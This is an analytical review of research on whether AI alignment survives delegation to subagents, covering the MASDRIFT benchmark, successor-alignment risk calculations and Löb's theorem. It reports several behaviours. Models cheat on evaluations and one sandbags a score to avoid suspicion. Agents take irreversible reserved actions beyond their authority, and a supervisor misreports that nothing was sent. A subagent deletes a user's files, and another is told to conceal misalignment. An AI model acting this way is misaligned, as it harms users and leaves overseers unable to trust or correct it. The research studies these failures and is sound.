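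They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and completing its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task, but 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This suggests that the late version was honest largely when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

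These versions had no safety training and the tests mostly involved coding, so the figures don't show how often released models behave this way. Some released models may also be hard to test. When researchers stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt instead, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote code the way users wanted. Other models chose the users' preference because they thought graders would reward it, so their choice only appeared aligned.

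The paper also cites a case from Anthropic that resembles A's behaviour in the shop. Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A model that seeks a high score can also distort measurements of what it can do. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It detected cheating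 more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup, although it thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by staff of METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how an automated scorer worked.

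Most of this evidence is about automated scores, and wanting a high score isn't the same as wanting a person's approval. A model might cheat on a test and still be honest with H if it doesn't think of H as a grader. But if H's rating is the score, as in the shop, the two aims are the same.

### What nobody has tested

No published study seems to have put an approval-seeking AI in charge of subagents and measured whether they help it deceive a human. The parts of such a chain do exist. According to the trade publication R&D World, GPT-5.6 Sol has an "ultra mode" that passes work to subagents. METR reports that incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. That is close to A asking B to remove the failed test, but a few incidents can't show how often B would agree or whether A was seeking approval.

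*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) is the closest experiment to this case. One AI receives a task and may refuse it, do it, or pass all or part of it to a second AI, which sees only the instruction. The first AI is usually under pressure to perform, such as a deadline. This gives it a reason to finish the task, but it may not want anyone's approval. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), a manager divides work among subagents, but the experiments don't make the manager seek approval. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) studies sycophancy between AIs, but in debates, where an agent may abandon a correct answer to agree with its peers.

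Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by training one copy of A to believe that H always reads the test logs and another to believe that H never does, then giving both the same B and the same failed test. If H heard about the failure less often when A expected no checks, that would be evidence that A was seeking approval. Repeating the experiment with a B instructed to serve H would show whether B's own aim could protect H from A's approval-seeking.

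## Sincere intermediaries that cannot make their subagents aligned

An intermediary that wants only to serve H may still fail to make B want the same. Christiano's definition allows honest mistakes, including building an unaligned AI by accident.

Suppose H runs a museum and asks A to build an AI, B, that answers visitors' questions. A trains B by rewarding it whenever a visitor marks a conversation as resolved, and expects this to teach B to be helpful. Instead, B learns to tell visitors that the exhibit they asked about has closed for the day, because they then give up and mark the conversation as resolved. A is trying to do what H wants, but B is trying to do something that neither H nor A wants.

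If A is aligned with H but can't make its subagent B aligned with A, that isn't a counterexample to transitivity. Transitivity requires B to be aligned with H only when A is aligned with H and B is aligned with A. Similarly, "taller than" is still transitive if Alice is taller than Bob but Bob is shorter than Carla.

The case does show that aligning only the first AI isn't enough. Even if intent alignment were transitive, each AI would still have to be aligned with whoever delegated to it, and A could be perfectly aligned yet lack the skill to build an aligned B.

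A stricter definition could count A as aligned only if every AI it builds is aligned too. Alignment would then be transitive by definition, but nobody could establish that A was aligned without first establishing the same for B and everything B might build.

The problem is limited in most of today's chains, where A doesn't train B, but it becomes more serious as AIs take over training and redesigning other AIs.

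### How a sincere AI can build the wrong subagent

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. It describes an agent that wants to save the world and starts a subagent that only tries to make money. The subagent may suggest plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world to make even more money. The first agent wanted money only as a means to save the world, but it failed to pass that purpose on to the subagent.

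An agent can also create subagents by accident. If it searches through many programs for one that works, some of them may pursue goals of their own. Such a program has an incentive to look aligned, whether or not it is. Training is a search of this kind, so if A trains B, B may have goals that A didn't choose.

A could test B before using it. Suppose the test passes every aligned model and rejects 90% of the unaligned ones. If half the models A builds are aligned, a model that passes has a 91% chance of being aligned. If only one in twenty is aligned, the chance is 34%. A can discard the failures and keep building until a model passes, but that model will still have only a 34% chance of being aligned. The strength of the evidence from a pass is the same in both cases, so A's confidence in a passing model should depend on how good A already is at building aligned models.

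Training models to pass the test makes the problem worse, because they can learn to pass it without becoming aligned. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure.

A's own caution may not carry over to B either. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from the best-looking fraction *f* of a range of plans it trusts on average, rather than taking the single best-looking plan. If it overrates plans in the whole range by at most *c* on average, it overrates its choice by at most *c*/*f* on average. With *c* = 0.1, this limit is 1 if it picks from the top 10% and 10 if it picks from the top 1%. But a quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers. It could follow this procedure and still choose to build a B that always takes the highest-scoring plan, and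 the limit would not apply to B's choices.

### A successor with a 90% chance of being aligned

Failures of this kind are also part of the dispute about gradual disempowerment. One proponent of the thesis imagines an AI that is aligned with its owner and offers to build a successor. An aligned successor would let the owner beat the competition, but the AI estimates only a 90% chance that the successor will be aligned. The proponent expects people under pressure to accept the offer.

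If A gives H an honest estimate of the risk that B will be misaligned, and H knowingly accepts that risk, A has made no mistake. If B then turns out to be misaligned, making A better at understanding H would not have prevented it, because H wanted A to take the risk.

A critic of the thesis accepted that AIs might fail to align their successors, but saw this as a one-time loss. With enough early effort, people might reach a point where AIs actively try to keep humans in power and to make themselves better aligned. The proponent expected the trade-off between safety and performance to persist. Even if developers knew how to align an AI, making sure that a particular AI was aligned would be expensive, and developers who skipped the checks would win.

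The proponent illustrated this with two competing teams of humans and AIs. The first team asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second asks for the same, provided that its humans are sure to stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the proponent expects the first team to survive, with its humans no longer in control.

The critic replied that the second team need not fall behind if its AI is aligned, because the AI can pursue power in the same ways and still let humans decide how to use what it gains. The critic then considered the case where alignment isn't solved. Suppose a careful company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind a careless rival to three months ahead. If it pauses for a month to work on safety, it stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month, which has a probability of 1/3. If the month's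 work has a 50% chance of succeeding, the company wins with an aligned AI 1/6 of the time, compared with 1/2 if alignment had required no extra work.

This calculation includes only one pause. If each new generation of AI required another month-long pause, the company's chance of still being ahead would fall to 1/6 after two pauses and to zero after three. The critic's conclusion therefore depends on the company not having to pause again for every successor.

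### When repeated risks leave a chance of success

The disagreement about one loss or many has a simple mathematical form. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the *k*th attempt to build an aligned successor fails, given that all the earlier attempts succeeded. The probability that every AI in a chain of *n* successors is aligned is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ⋯ (1 − *p*ₙ)

If each attempt to align a successor has a 10% risk of failure, the probability that ten attempts all succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the risk instead halves with each attempt, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the probability that all of them succeed stays above 0.81, however many successors there are.

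Even if the risks shrink toward zero, the probability of success may do the same. For example, if the risks are 10%, then a half of 10%, then a third of 10%, and so on, their sum grows without limit, which drives the probability of success toward zero.

| Successors | Risk stays at 10% | Risk is 10% divided by the step number | Risk halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
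| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

An endless chain has a nonzero chance of success if and only if the sum of its risks, *S*, is finite and no single attempt is certain to fail. The probability of success is at least 1 − *S* and at most e^(−*S*). The halving risks add up to 0.2, so the probability is between 0.80 and 0.82.

For a short chain, the total risk of misalignment matters more than whether the risk shrinks with each successor. If each successor had a 1% risk of being misaligned, an endless chain would eventually fail, but ten successors would still all be aligned about 90% of the time. The critic could therefore be right in practice even if the risk never shrank, as long as it was small and people didn't need many successors.

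The chance of success could also drop only once, because all the attempts depend on the same method. Suppose there is a 90% chance that A's training method works, and that if it works once, it works every time. The first attempt then has a 10% risk of failure and the later ones add none, so the chance of success is 90% for a chain of any length. But a method that works on AIs slightly more capable than A might stop working on much more capable ones.

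The formula treats each failure as final. If H catches half of the unaligned successors in time and has the AI above them try again, a chain of ten steps, each with a 10% risk of failure, succeeds about 58% of the time instead of 35%. But H's ability to catch failures probably declines further down the chain, because the later AIs are more capable and H understands less of what they do.

The risk may fall, as the critic expects, because later AIs may be better at alignment research and an aligned AI would want to use that ability. Competition works against this, because an owner who accepted a 10% risk to beat a rival last year may face the same choice again this year. The owner could cap the *total* risk at the start, for instance at 20%, and allow 10% for the first successor, 5% for the second and so on. But the owner would find it hard to refuse a second successor that also carried a 10%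 risk if the rival had already accepted one.

In a separate discussion, someone suggested that AIs would refuse to build unsafe AIs for the same reason that people had. The reply was that nothing in the way people develop AI ensures that they choose the safe kind, and that language models are plausibly aligned only because they imitate humans, while other approaches lack this advantage. If A is a language model and builds B by a different method, B may lack whatever made A trustworthy, however much A cares about the result.

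### What it takes to trust a successor

Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem *robust delegation*. An agent wants to build a more intelligent successor that will reliably pursue the first agent's goals. Each has all the power in a sense, the first agent because it decides what to build and the successor because it is so much more intelligent.

The task is also hard for the successor. They compare it to helping a toddler, who may be too confused about the world to have clear goals and can seem to want almost anything if you ask in the right way. A well-meaning B that is far more intelligent than A might have similar trouble working out what A wants.

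The first agent also has to trust its successor without knowing exactly what it will do, since an agent that could work out every step itself would gain little by delegating. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of trust *Vingean reflection*. People rely on it when they plan a driving route before visiting a new city but leave the smaller decisions to their future selves.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied a version of this problem in 2013 under the name "tiling agents", in which an agent tries to ensure it can trust its future selves. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle for agents that rely on proof.

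Suppose A and B act only when they can prove that an action is safe, and both use the same axioms and rules of logic, *T*. A would like to approve B without checking each of B's future actions. It might reason as follows:

1. B will delete a file only if *T* proves that deleting it is safe.
2. If *T* proves that deleting the file is safe, then deleting it is safe.
3. Therefore, B will delete a file only if deleting it is safe.

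The second step seems obvious, but A has to prove it using *T*. Löb's theorem states that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", then *T* also proves *P* itself. If □*P* means "*T* proves *P*", the theorem is

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

So A can prove the second step for a particular file only if *T* already proves that deleting that file is safe. A would have to be able to do B's work before trusting B to do it. If *T* proved the second step for every statement, it would prove every statement, including "2 + 2 = 5".

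The proof of the theorem uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself: "If *T* proves *S*, then *P*." Ordinary methods of logic allow one to construct such a sentence. The rest goes like this:

1. If *T* proves *S*, then it also proves that it proves *S*. It can combine these two facts to prove *P*. So □*S* → □*P*.
2. We are assuming that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Together with the first step, this gives □*S* → *P*.
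3. But □*S* → *P* is exactly what *S* states, so *T* has now proved *S*.
4. *T* can verify that it has proved *S*, which gives □*S*. With the second step, this gives *P*.

One way around the obstacle is for B to use weaker axioms than A. A could have an extra axiom stating that whatever B's system proves is true, and could then approve B without checking each action. B could trust a third AI, C, in the same way if C's axioms were weaker still. But each successor has one fewer of these extra axioms, so if A starts with five, the chain can have only five successors. Each successor can also prove less than the AI before it, even though the purpose was to build more capable agents.

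Dropping the demand for a reason causes the opposite problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe a *procrastination paradox*, in which agents that trust their future selves without reason put off a task forever because they can always do it later. In a delegation chain, A might leave a safety check to B because it trusts B to get it done, and B might leave it to C for the same reason. Each AI's decision looks harmless, but if the chain never ends, no AI does the check.

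Existing results on Vingean reflection apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as ones that aim for a good enough result instead of the best one. Language models act without waiting for a proof, and Löb's theorem doesn't stop A from concluding from tests that B is probably safe. The obstacle is still relevant if A trusts B mainly because B thinks the way A does. That is a good reason only if A's thinking is sound, and A can't establish this using only that same thinking.

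### Whether each generation can align the next

In the most optimistic account of a long chain, no AI has to align another that is far more intelligent than itself. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is a reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are almost certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The essay accepts that AI takeover is plausible but argues that the book's argument doesn't justify such confidence.

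In the essay's second scenario, developers start with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that take human experts about 12 months. They don't have to trust it with unlimited power, which the author thinks would be too much to ask of most people. They ask it to build an AI they can trust with 24-month tasks, then ask that AI to build one for harder tasks or other fields, and so on. Each generation only has to align a slightly more capable successor.

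The essay suggests two ways for a weaker AI to train a stronger one. Many 12-month agents could together judge one 24-month agent. Or a 12-month agent could collect difficult forecasting questions from the past, look up the answers, and use them to grade the stronger agent's forecasts, even though it couldn't have made those forecasts itself.

For this to work, building a trustworthy 24-month agent must itself be a task of 12 months or less. Building its successor must then be a task of 24 months or less, and so on up the chain. If the work of aligning a successor grows faster than the AIs' abilities, the chain stops or its later links become unreliable. Getting from one-year tasks to thousand-year tasks would take ten doublings, and with a 10% risk of failure at each, the whole chain would succeed about 35% of the time.

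According to the essay, Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would be too intelligent to trust, and that an honest human-level AI would admit it couldn't solve the problem. The essay argues that this overestimates what the first AI needs to do. A system that developers can trust with one-year research tasks might be enough, especially if they run thousands of copies.

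A commenter objected that this assumes the hardest part is already solved. Training can only reward what the overseer can recognise, so developers can't reward aligned behaviour if they can't identify it. In an early experiment, a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because this was easier than holding one and fooled the human judges. The commenter expected the same problem with arguments about whether an alignment plan will work.

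The author answered by imagining superintelligent AIs that build vast structures around stars in 2035. Humans couldn't supervise the work, but a slightly weaker AI could. So the question is whether that AI is aligned with us, which depends on whether the even weaker AI that trained it was, and so on back to the first AI.

This reply follows the chain back to its start, which works only if each AI was also *able* to align its successor. The author supports this by arguing that the amount of work AIs can put into oversight grows with their abilities. But this is a claim about skill, so it needs separate support at every step and doesn't follow from the first AI's good intentions.

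A critic of a similar proposal compared it to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on until the first group is supposedly in charge of a government of geniuses. The proposal's defender wanted to replace "controlling" with "creating", and agreed that the humans wouldn't control the last AIs, which would be able to do something else. But the defender argued that the humans could still *trust* them, because each AI would have been right to trust the next.

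The critic also asked how the first step could succeed if humans can't tell good ideas about alignment from bad ones. If a funder held essay contests about its own mistakes, and the judges always gave the prize to someone who reassured them, an AI trained on their decisions would learn to be reassuring. The defender proposed training the AI mainly on tasks whose results people can check, then teaching it to improve its views the way reasonable people do. If it responded sensibly to new evidence, its conclusions after a long period of work should be about as good as the ones humans would reach.

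The two sides therefore disagree about whether good behaviour on tasks people can check will extend to tasks they can't. The defender's proposal would avoid copying the judges' existing mistakes, but it still requires people to recognise good reasoning about a subject that confuses them. An AI could reason well in every case they examine and badly in cases they can't follow.

### What current models and tests can show

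*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* offers some evidence that good behaviour extends beyond training. Models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, have also followed instructions in other languages and in programming. The author also reports that Claude answered unusual ethical dilemmas much as a trustworthy person would, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

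A commenter pointed out that Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour. METR more recently found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in its tests, which suggests the problem hasn't gone away. Software can check whether a model has tampered with the tests for its code, but it's much harder to check whether a change to an AI's training makes the AI more likely to follow instructions or merely better at avoiding oversight.

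Neither side's evidence establishes how often an aligned A fails to build an aligned B, which is the probability that matters for a chain. The author thought early research AIs might or might not scheme against their developers. The commenter who had raised the overseer problem replied with the example of the last digit of 139!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 139. Someone who hasn't thought about it might consider every digit equally likely, but the product includes 10, so the last digit must be 0. Likewise, a "90% chance" may only mean that nobody has yet found why an attempt will succeed or fail.

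Researchers could get better estimates from experiments, for example by giving A models with known faults to correct. Even if A's real failure rate were 26%, it would succeed with ten models out of ten about 5% of the time. To rule out a failure rate of 1% by the same standard, researchers would need 299 successes in a row. In the chain whose risks halve each time, the tenth step has a risk of 0.02%, and confirming that would take about 15,000 successes.

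So even if the risks did shrink quickly enough, H could not confirm this for long by testing each link. H would need some understanding of *why* the method works, or would have to take the later AIs' word for it, which is evidence only if alignment held across the earlier links.

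## What experiments on multi-agent systems show

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI that sincerely serves another AI also serves the person that other AI works for. Researchers have instead measured whether agents still follow a user's limits after work passes from one agent to another, which is easier to observe.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call the general problem *constraint drift*. On their account, a constraint has force if the acting agent has it at hand, it is attached to the permission the agent is using, something can check the action against it, and people can later reconstruct why the system allowed the action. Drift occurs when any of these conditions weakens. For example, a rule against deleting files outside one folder might become "clean up irrelevant files" in a summary, or an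 agent might delete a failing test so that it can report success. Losing a constraint at a handoff is therefore only one kind of drift. This is a position paper and most of its examples are hypothetical, but a later benchmark measures how often such failures happen.

### Office tasks with reserved actions

For *MASDRIFT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 harmless office tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and customer support. In one, the user asks the agents to check this week's supplier bills and prepare a batch of payments for approval. The agents have tools to look up the bills and draft the batch, but also to issue the payments and post them to the ledger, which the user doesn't allow without approval. Each task has about three such restricted actions, and 99% of these are irreversible. Nobody tries to trick the agents, so any pressure to overstep comes from the ordinary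 tendency to finish a job.

Xu and colleagues gave the tasks to single agents, to networks of two to eight peers that could pass work to one another, and to hierarchies. In a hierarchy, supervisors divide up the work and the workers at the bottom carry it out. Hierarchies with one, two and three levels of supervisors had 3, 7 and 15 agents respectively. The table averages the results across five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

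| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer networks | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Hierarchy, one level | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Across all the hierarchies, including one with specialised roles, agents overstepped in 11.7% of tasks on average. Networks of eight peers overstepped in only 0.6%, so the number of agents doesn't explain the higher rate in hierarchies. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the peer that receives the request acts on it directly, whereas every worker in a hierarchy gets a restatement of it. But with DeepSeek, peers disclosed sensitive information to the wrong audience in up to 18% of tasks, compared with at most 12.7% for hierarchies.

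Deeper hierarchies also make many more tool calls. DeepSeek made about 7 calls per task alone, 19 in a one-level hierarchy and 90 in a three-level one. Reserved actions made up about 0.1% of its calls when it worked alone, 0.8% with one level and 1.2% with three. Most of the increase in DeepSeek's reserved actions between one level and three therefore comes from making more calls. For Qwen, the share of calls that were reserved actions rose more than fivefold between one level and three, so the number of calls explains less of the increase.

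The agents' standing instructions differed too. The single agent's instructions made it responsible for "staying within what the user asked for". Workers in a hierarchy had instructions to complete their part from start to finish, using every relevant tool, and to stay within the scope of their handoff. This difference might explain some of the gap between single agents and hierarchies.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of depth from the effects of extra handoffs and tool calls. They also used only English-language tasks with simulated tools, and tested neither coding nor the open web. They ran each combination of task, model and arrangement once, so small differences could be due to chance.

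Single agents may also do worse when limits are less explicit. *DelegationBench* (2026) summarises an evaluation in which agents exceeded their authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they asked the user first. Another benchmark, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), includes a case in which an agent may read a programming forum to diagnose an error but has no permission to post there. An agent that posts a question can complete its task and still exceed its authority, so the benchmark scores task completion and staying within authority separately.

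### Where the limit disappears

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a school asks a clinic for a child's immunisation record. The user wants the agents to prepare the record for a nurse to review before anything goes to the school. The chief supervisor passes this condition on correctly to two team supervisors. One team supervisor forwards an empty message to its two workers, who each send the record to the school. The other team stops at a draft and asks the user. The chief supervisor then wrongly reports that nobody has sent anything.

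Part of the cause is the software, which includes in each handoff only what the sender wrote immediately before transferring the task. If the supervisor writes nothing, the handoff is empty. The workers could still infer the goal from their subtask, but not the condition attached to the goal.

Xu and colleagues had another AI compare each handoff with the user's limit to find such losses across thousands of runs. On a test set labeled by humans, this judge was right 91% of the time and caught 83% of the losses. It placed 88% of all losses at the first handoff, and even in three-level hierarchies it placed 72% there, which suggests that checking the first handoff would catch most losses.

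However, that finding depends heavily on one model, because at least three quarters of the losses come from the two kinds of team led by GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts for some other models are unreliable. For example, the breakdown lists 733 losses for Qwen, but the loss rates elsewhere in the paper imply about 55.

More importantly, most violations don't seem to result from constraint loss. In three-level hierarchies, the four models other than Sol took reserved actions in about 24.5% of tasks, but the judge found a lost limit in only about 3.6%. Even if every lost limit led to a violation, at least 85% of the violations would have happened in runs where the judge found no lost limit. The judge's mistakes could explain some of this. Agents might also have received the limit and ignored it, or taken a finished draft as a sign that the user had approved it. Clearer handoffs would do little to prevent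 violations of that kind.

### A strong lead with weaker workers

Teams entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol lost the user's limit in 44.7% of runs but took a reserved action in at most 1.5% of tasks in any arrangement. Teams entirely of the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano lost the limit in 1.2% of runs but took reserved actions more often. Xu and colleagues also tested a mixed team, with Sol as the chief supervisor and Nano in every other role. Developers have a financial reason to build such teams because the cheaper model does most of the work.

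| Team | What happened | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Sol | Limit lost | 63.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |
| | Reserved action taken | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol leading Nano | Limit lost | 57.0% | 37.5% | 67.5% |
| | Reserved action taken | 2.7% | 32.0% | 39.5% |
| All Nano | Limit lost | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| | Reserved action taken | 6.0% | 7.7% | 15.3% |

When the hierarchy with specialised roles is included, the mixed team took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for Sol alone and about 9.4% for Nano alone. A developer who tested Sol and Nano separately would therefore underestimate the risk of combining them.

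Xu and colleagues conclude that Sol drops the limit and Nano acts on the instructions that remain. The one-level hierarchy doesn't fit this well. When Sol wrote directly to Nano workers, the limit was missing in 57% of runs, yet the team overstepped less often than a one-level team made up only of Nano. Overstepping jumped only when Nano also supervised, even though the limit went missing less often in those runs. Overstepping may depend more on pairing a careless lead with a weak middle supervisor than with weak workers. The immunisation record fits this pattern, since Sol passed on the condition and a Nano supervisor lost it.

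The results for all-Sol teams are also less certain than the rest, because Sol appears to have run on only 200 tasks per arrangement, a third of the full set. All of its percentages are multiples of half a point, and its token totals match that number of tasks. If so, a rate of 1.0% means two tasks.

The paper compares these results to an incident from July 2026. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project folder. According to Xu and colleagues, a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory instead, and other users reported similar losses, including a production database. They say OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent that had full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had warned in Sol's safety documentation that the model could go beyond what a user intended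 and take destructive actions that a task didn't require.

The incident shows that a subagent can overstep a limit implied by an ordinary request, but it is less clear whether this happened for the reason the benchmark suggests. All-Sol teams rarely overstepped in the office tasks, so if the subagent was also Sol, the incident resembles the least common result in the table.

### Checking the request or passing permissions down

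Xu and colleagues tested two remedies that use written rules. A separate AI reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a rule for each tool. For the supplier payments, agents may look up the bills immediately but may issue a payment only after the user approves.

The first remedy stores these rules outside the chain and checks every tool call against them, regardless of what the handoffs contain. The system then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. The second remedy sends the rules down the chain with each handoff. A delegating agent can tighten the rules but not loosen them.

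The table shows the percentage of tasks in which a team took a reserved action, then the percentage it completed, averaged over all peer networks and hierarchies.

| Team | No remedy | Check against the request | Pass permissions down |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5 / 94.0 | 5.1 / 94.7 | 0.0 / 87.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6 / 94.9 | 3.1 / 93.0 | 0.0 / 65.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2 / 90.1 | 2.0 / 91.2 | 0.0 / 85.1 |
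| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 / 84.5 | 5.2 / 80.4 | 0.2 / 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6 / 94.7 | 0.4 / 93.5 | 0.0 / 86.7 |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5 / 94.2 | 2.0 / 89.7 | 0.0 / 57.9 |

Passing permissions down almost eliminated reserved actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the task required. Delegating agents couldn't foresee what the agents below them would need, so they tightened the rules too much. The rule that authority may shrink but never grow sets no lower limit, so an agent can be left with too little authority to be useful to H, for example if it can't open the list of bills.

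Better judgement about permissions might reduce this drawback. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a lead agent to choose what each subagent may access. In one example, the agents use satellite images, survey data and legal documents to decide whether a reported boundary change is justified. The trained agent gave its three subagents narrower access than an untrained one did, and the team still finished the task. Narrow permissions therefore don't always prevent agents from doing the work, although one example doesn't show how often this approach succeeds.

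The table understates how well checking against the request works, because Xu and colleagues' simulated user approves everything. If the system asks to issue a payment, the user agrees, and the payment counts as a reserved action. When the researchers replayed the runs with every request for confirmation refused, reserved actions fell to 0.1% of tasks or less. Completion fell by a further 5.8 points for Sol and by 1.1 points or less for the others. The agents couldn't change their plans after a refusal, so these losses may be larger than they would be in practice. The remedy therefore depends on H reading the requests for confirmation instead of approving them automatically.

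Constraint loss in all-Sol teams also fell from 44.7% to 1.1% when the check was added. This is surprising because a check on tool calls can't by itself change what a supervisor writes. The agents' instructions also included information about the rules, which is probably why the limits reappeared in the handoffs. If so, some of the benefit may come from reminding agents of the rules.

Li and colleagues propose a stricter system along similar lines. It stores each limit as a digitally signed record with a version number and an expiry date, and compares every important action with the current record. An agent working from an old handoff couldn't use a permission that H has withdrawn. This guarantee holds only if software can correctly predict the effects of each action, which is much easier for a limit like "don't delete files outside this folder" than for "don't embarrass the client".

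### Whether each handoff loses a fixed share

A simple way to predict what happens in longer chains is to assume that every handoff loses the same share of the person's intent. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D use this model as an illustration. If each handoff loses a share *ε*, the share lost after *k* handoffs is

1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ

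Darapaneni and colleagues present a conceptual model in which each handoff loses 3% of the remaining intent, so a chain loses 14.1% of the original intent after five handoffs and 26.3% after ten. The 3% is assumed rather than measured, and they list how such losses build up in real chains as an open question.

Xu and colleagues' data disagree with the model in several ways:

- **Losses are concentrated at the start.** With a 3% loss per handoff, only 34% of the losses in a chain of three handoffs would come at the first one. In the three-level hierarchies, 72% did.
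- **Deeper hierarchies don't lose limits more often.** The average for the five models was 14.7% with one level, 10.4% with two and 12.9% with three. The model predicts a steady increase.
- **Violations grow faster than the model predicts.** A loss of 2.7% per level would give 5.3% after two levels and 7.9% after three, but agents took reserved actions in 11.7% and 19.8% of tasks.
- **The loss depends on who writes the handoff.** In one-level hierarchies, Sol lost the limit in 63.5% of runs and Qwen in 0.7%.

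Unlike a simple chain, a hierarchy has several branches, and a loss on any branch counts. The extra branches in deeper hierarchies should make losses more common, so they don't explain why the loss rate stayed roughly level.

How much is lost in a handoff also depends on the kind of information. *EAIR* (2026), a study of simulated business teams, found that 137 of 146 summaries at the first handoff left out the manager's expression of uncertainty, while the scope of the task changed in at most 3.3% of cases at any handoff. In one run, an agent noticed that an approval was missing and later sent an email claiming that the team had the approval.

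Other estimates of the loss from delegation are much higher than 3%. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) estimates that a system with two tiers of agents keeps 53.6% of what a single agent would deliver, one with three tiers 28.7% and one with four 15.4%. It treats these losses as upper bounds. Faulty handoffs account for only a small part of them, reducing the result by about 6% per tier. Xu and colleagues instead found that deeper hierarchies completed *more* of their tasks. The two papers measure different things, but together they suggest that a task's goal survives delegation better than its details and conditions.

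### Harmful requests under delegation

*Delegated Misalignment* tests whether six models still refuse 49 hazardous tasks when the tasks are delegated, and finds that their refusals often weaken. GPT-5 fully complied with 22.5% of the tasks when working alone, but with 61.2% when working as the subordinate of a more permissive AI. When DeepSeek-V3.2 delegated to a copy of itself, full compliance rose from 30.6% to 77.6%.

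By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 20.4% alone to 4.1% when it delegated to a copy of itself. It refused more often when delegating than when working alone, and the copy refused many of the tasks it received. Adding a second AI can therefore add another check, as well as create a way around the first AI's refusals.

The comparison changes two things at once, because the delegating AI was also under pressure to perform. Without the pressure, DeepSeek's figure fell to 46.9%, still well above the 30.6% it reached alone. Telling the delegating AI that it would be held responsible for its subordinate reduced full compliance to 22.4% for DeepSeek, but the same message raised it from 36.7% to 53.1% for GPT-5 delegating to a copy of itself. That increase amounts to only eight of 49 tasks, all scored by a single AI judge.

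These results concern limits that developers place on users, not how well a chain serves its user. An AI that complies with a harmful request from H is doing what H wants, so more compliance under delegation is bad for safety but doesn't count against transitivity.

When GPT-5 delegated to a copy of itself, it passed on the harmful purpose in only 2% of the tasks, but the subordinate's work fully served that purpose in 36.7%. The subordinate sees only the instruction, so it may often not have known what the work was for.

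### From behaviour to motives

These studies record what agents do and what information they receive, so they can provide possible counterexamples to transitivity but can't confirm any.

The workers that sent the immunisation record seem to have been sincerely trying to do the job as they understood it, and nobody had told them about the nurse. But they would have acted the same way if they cared only about marking the task as complete. Agents in the other half of the hierarchy responded to the condition when they received it, which makes sincerity more plausible but doesn't prove it.

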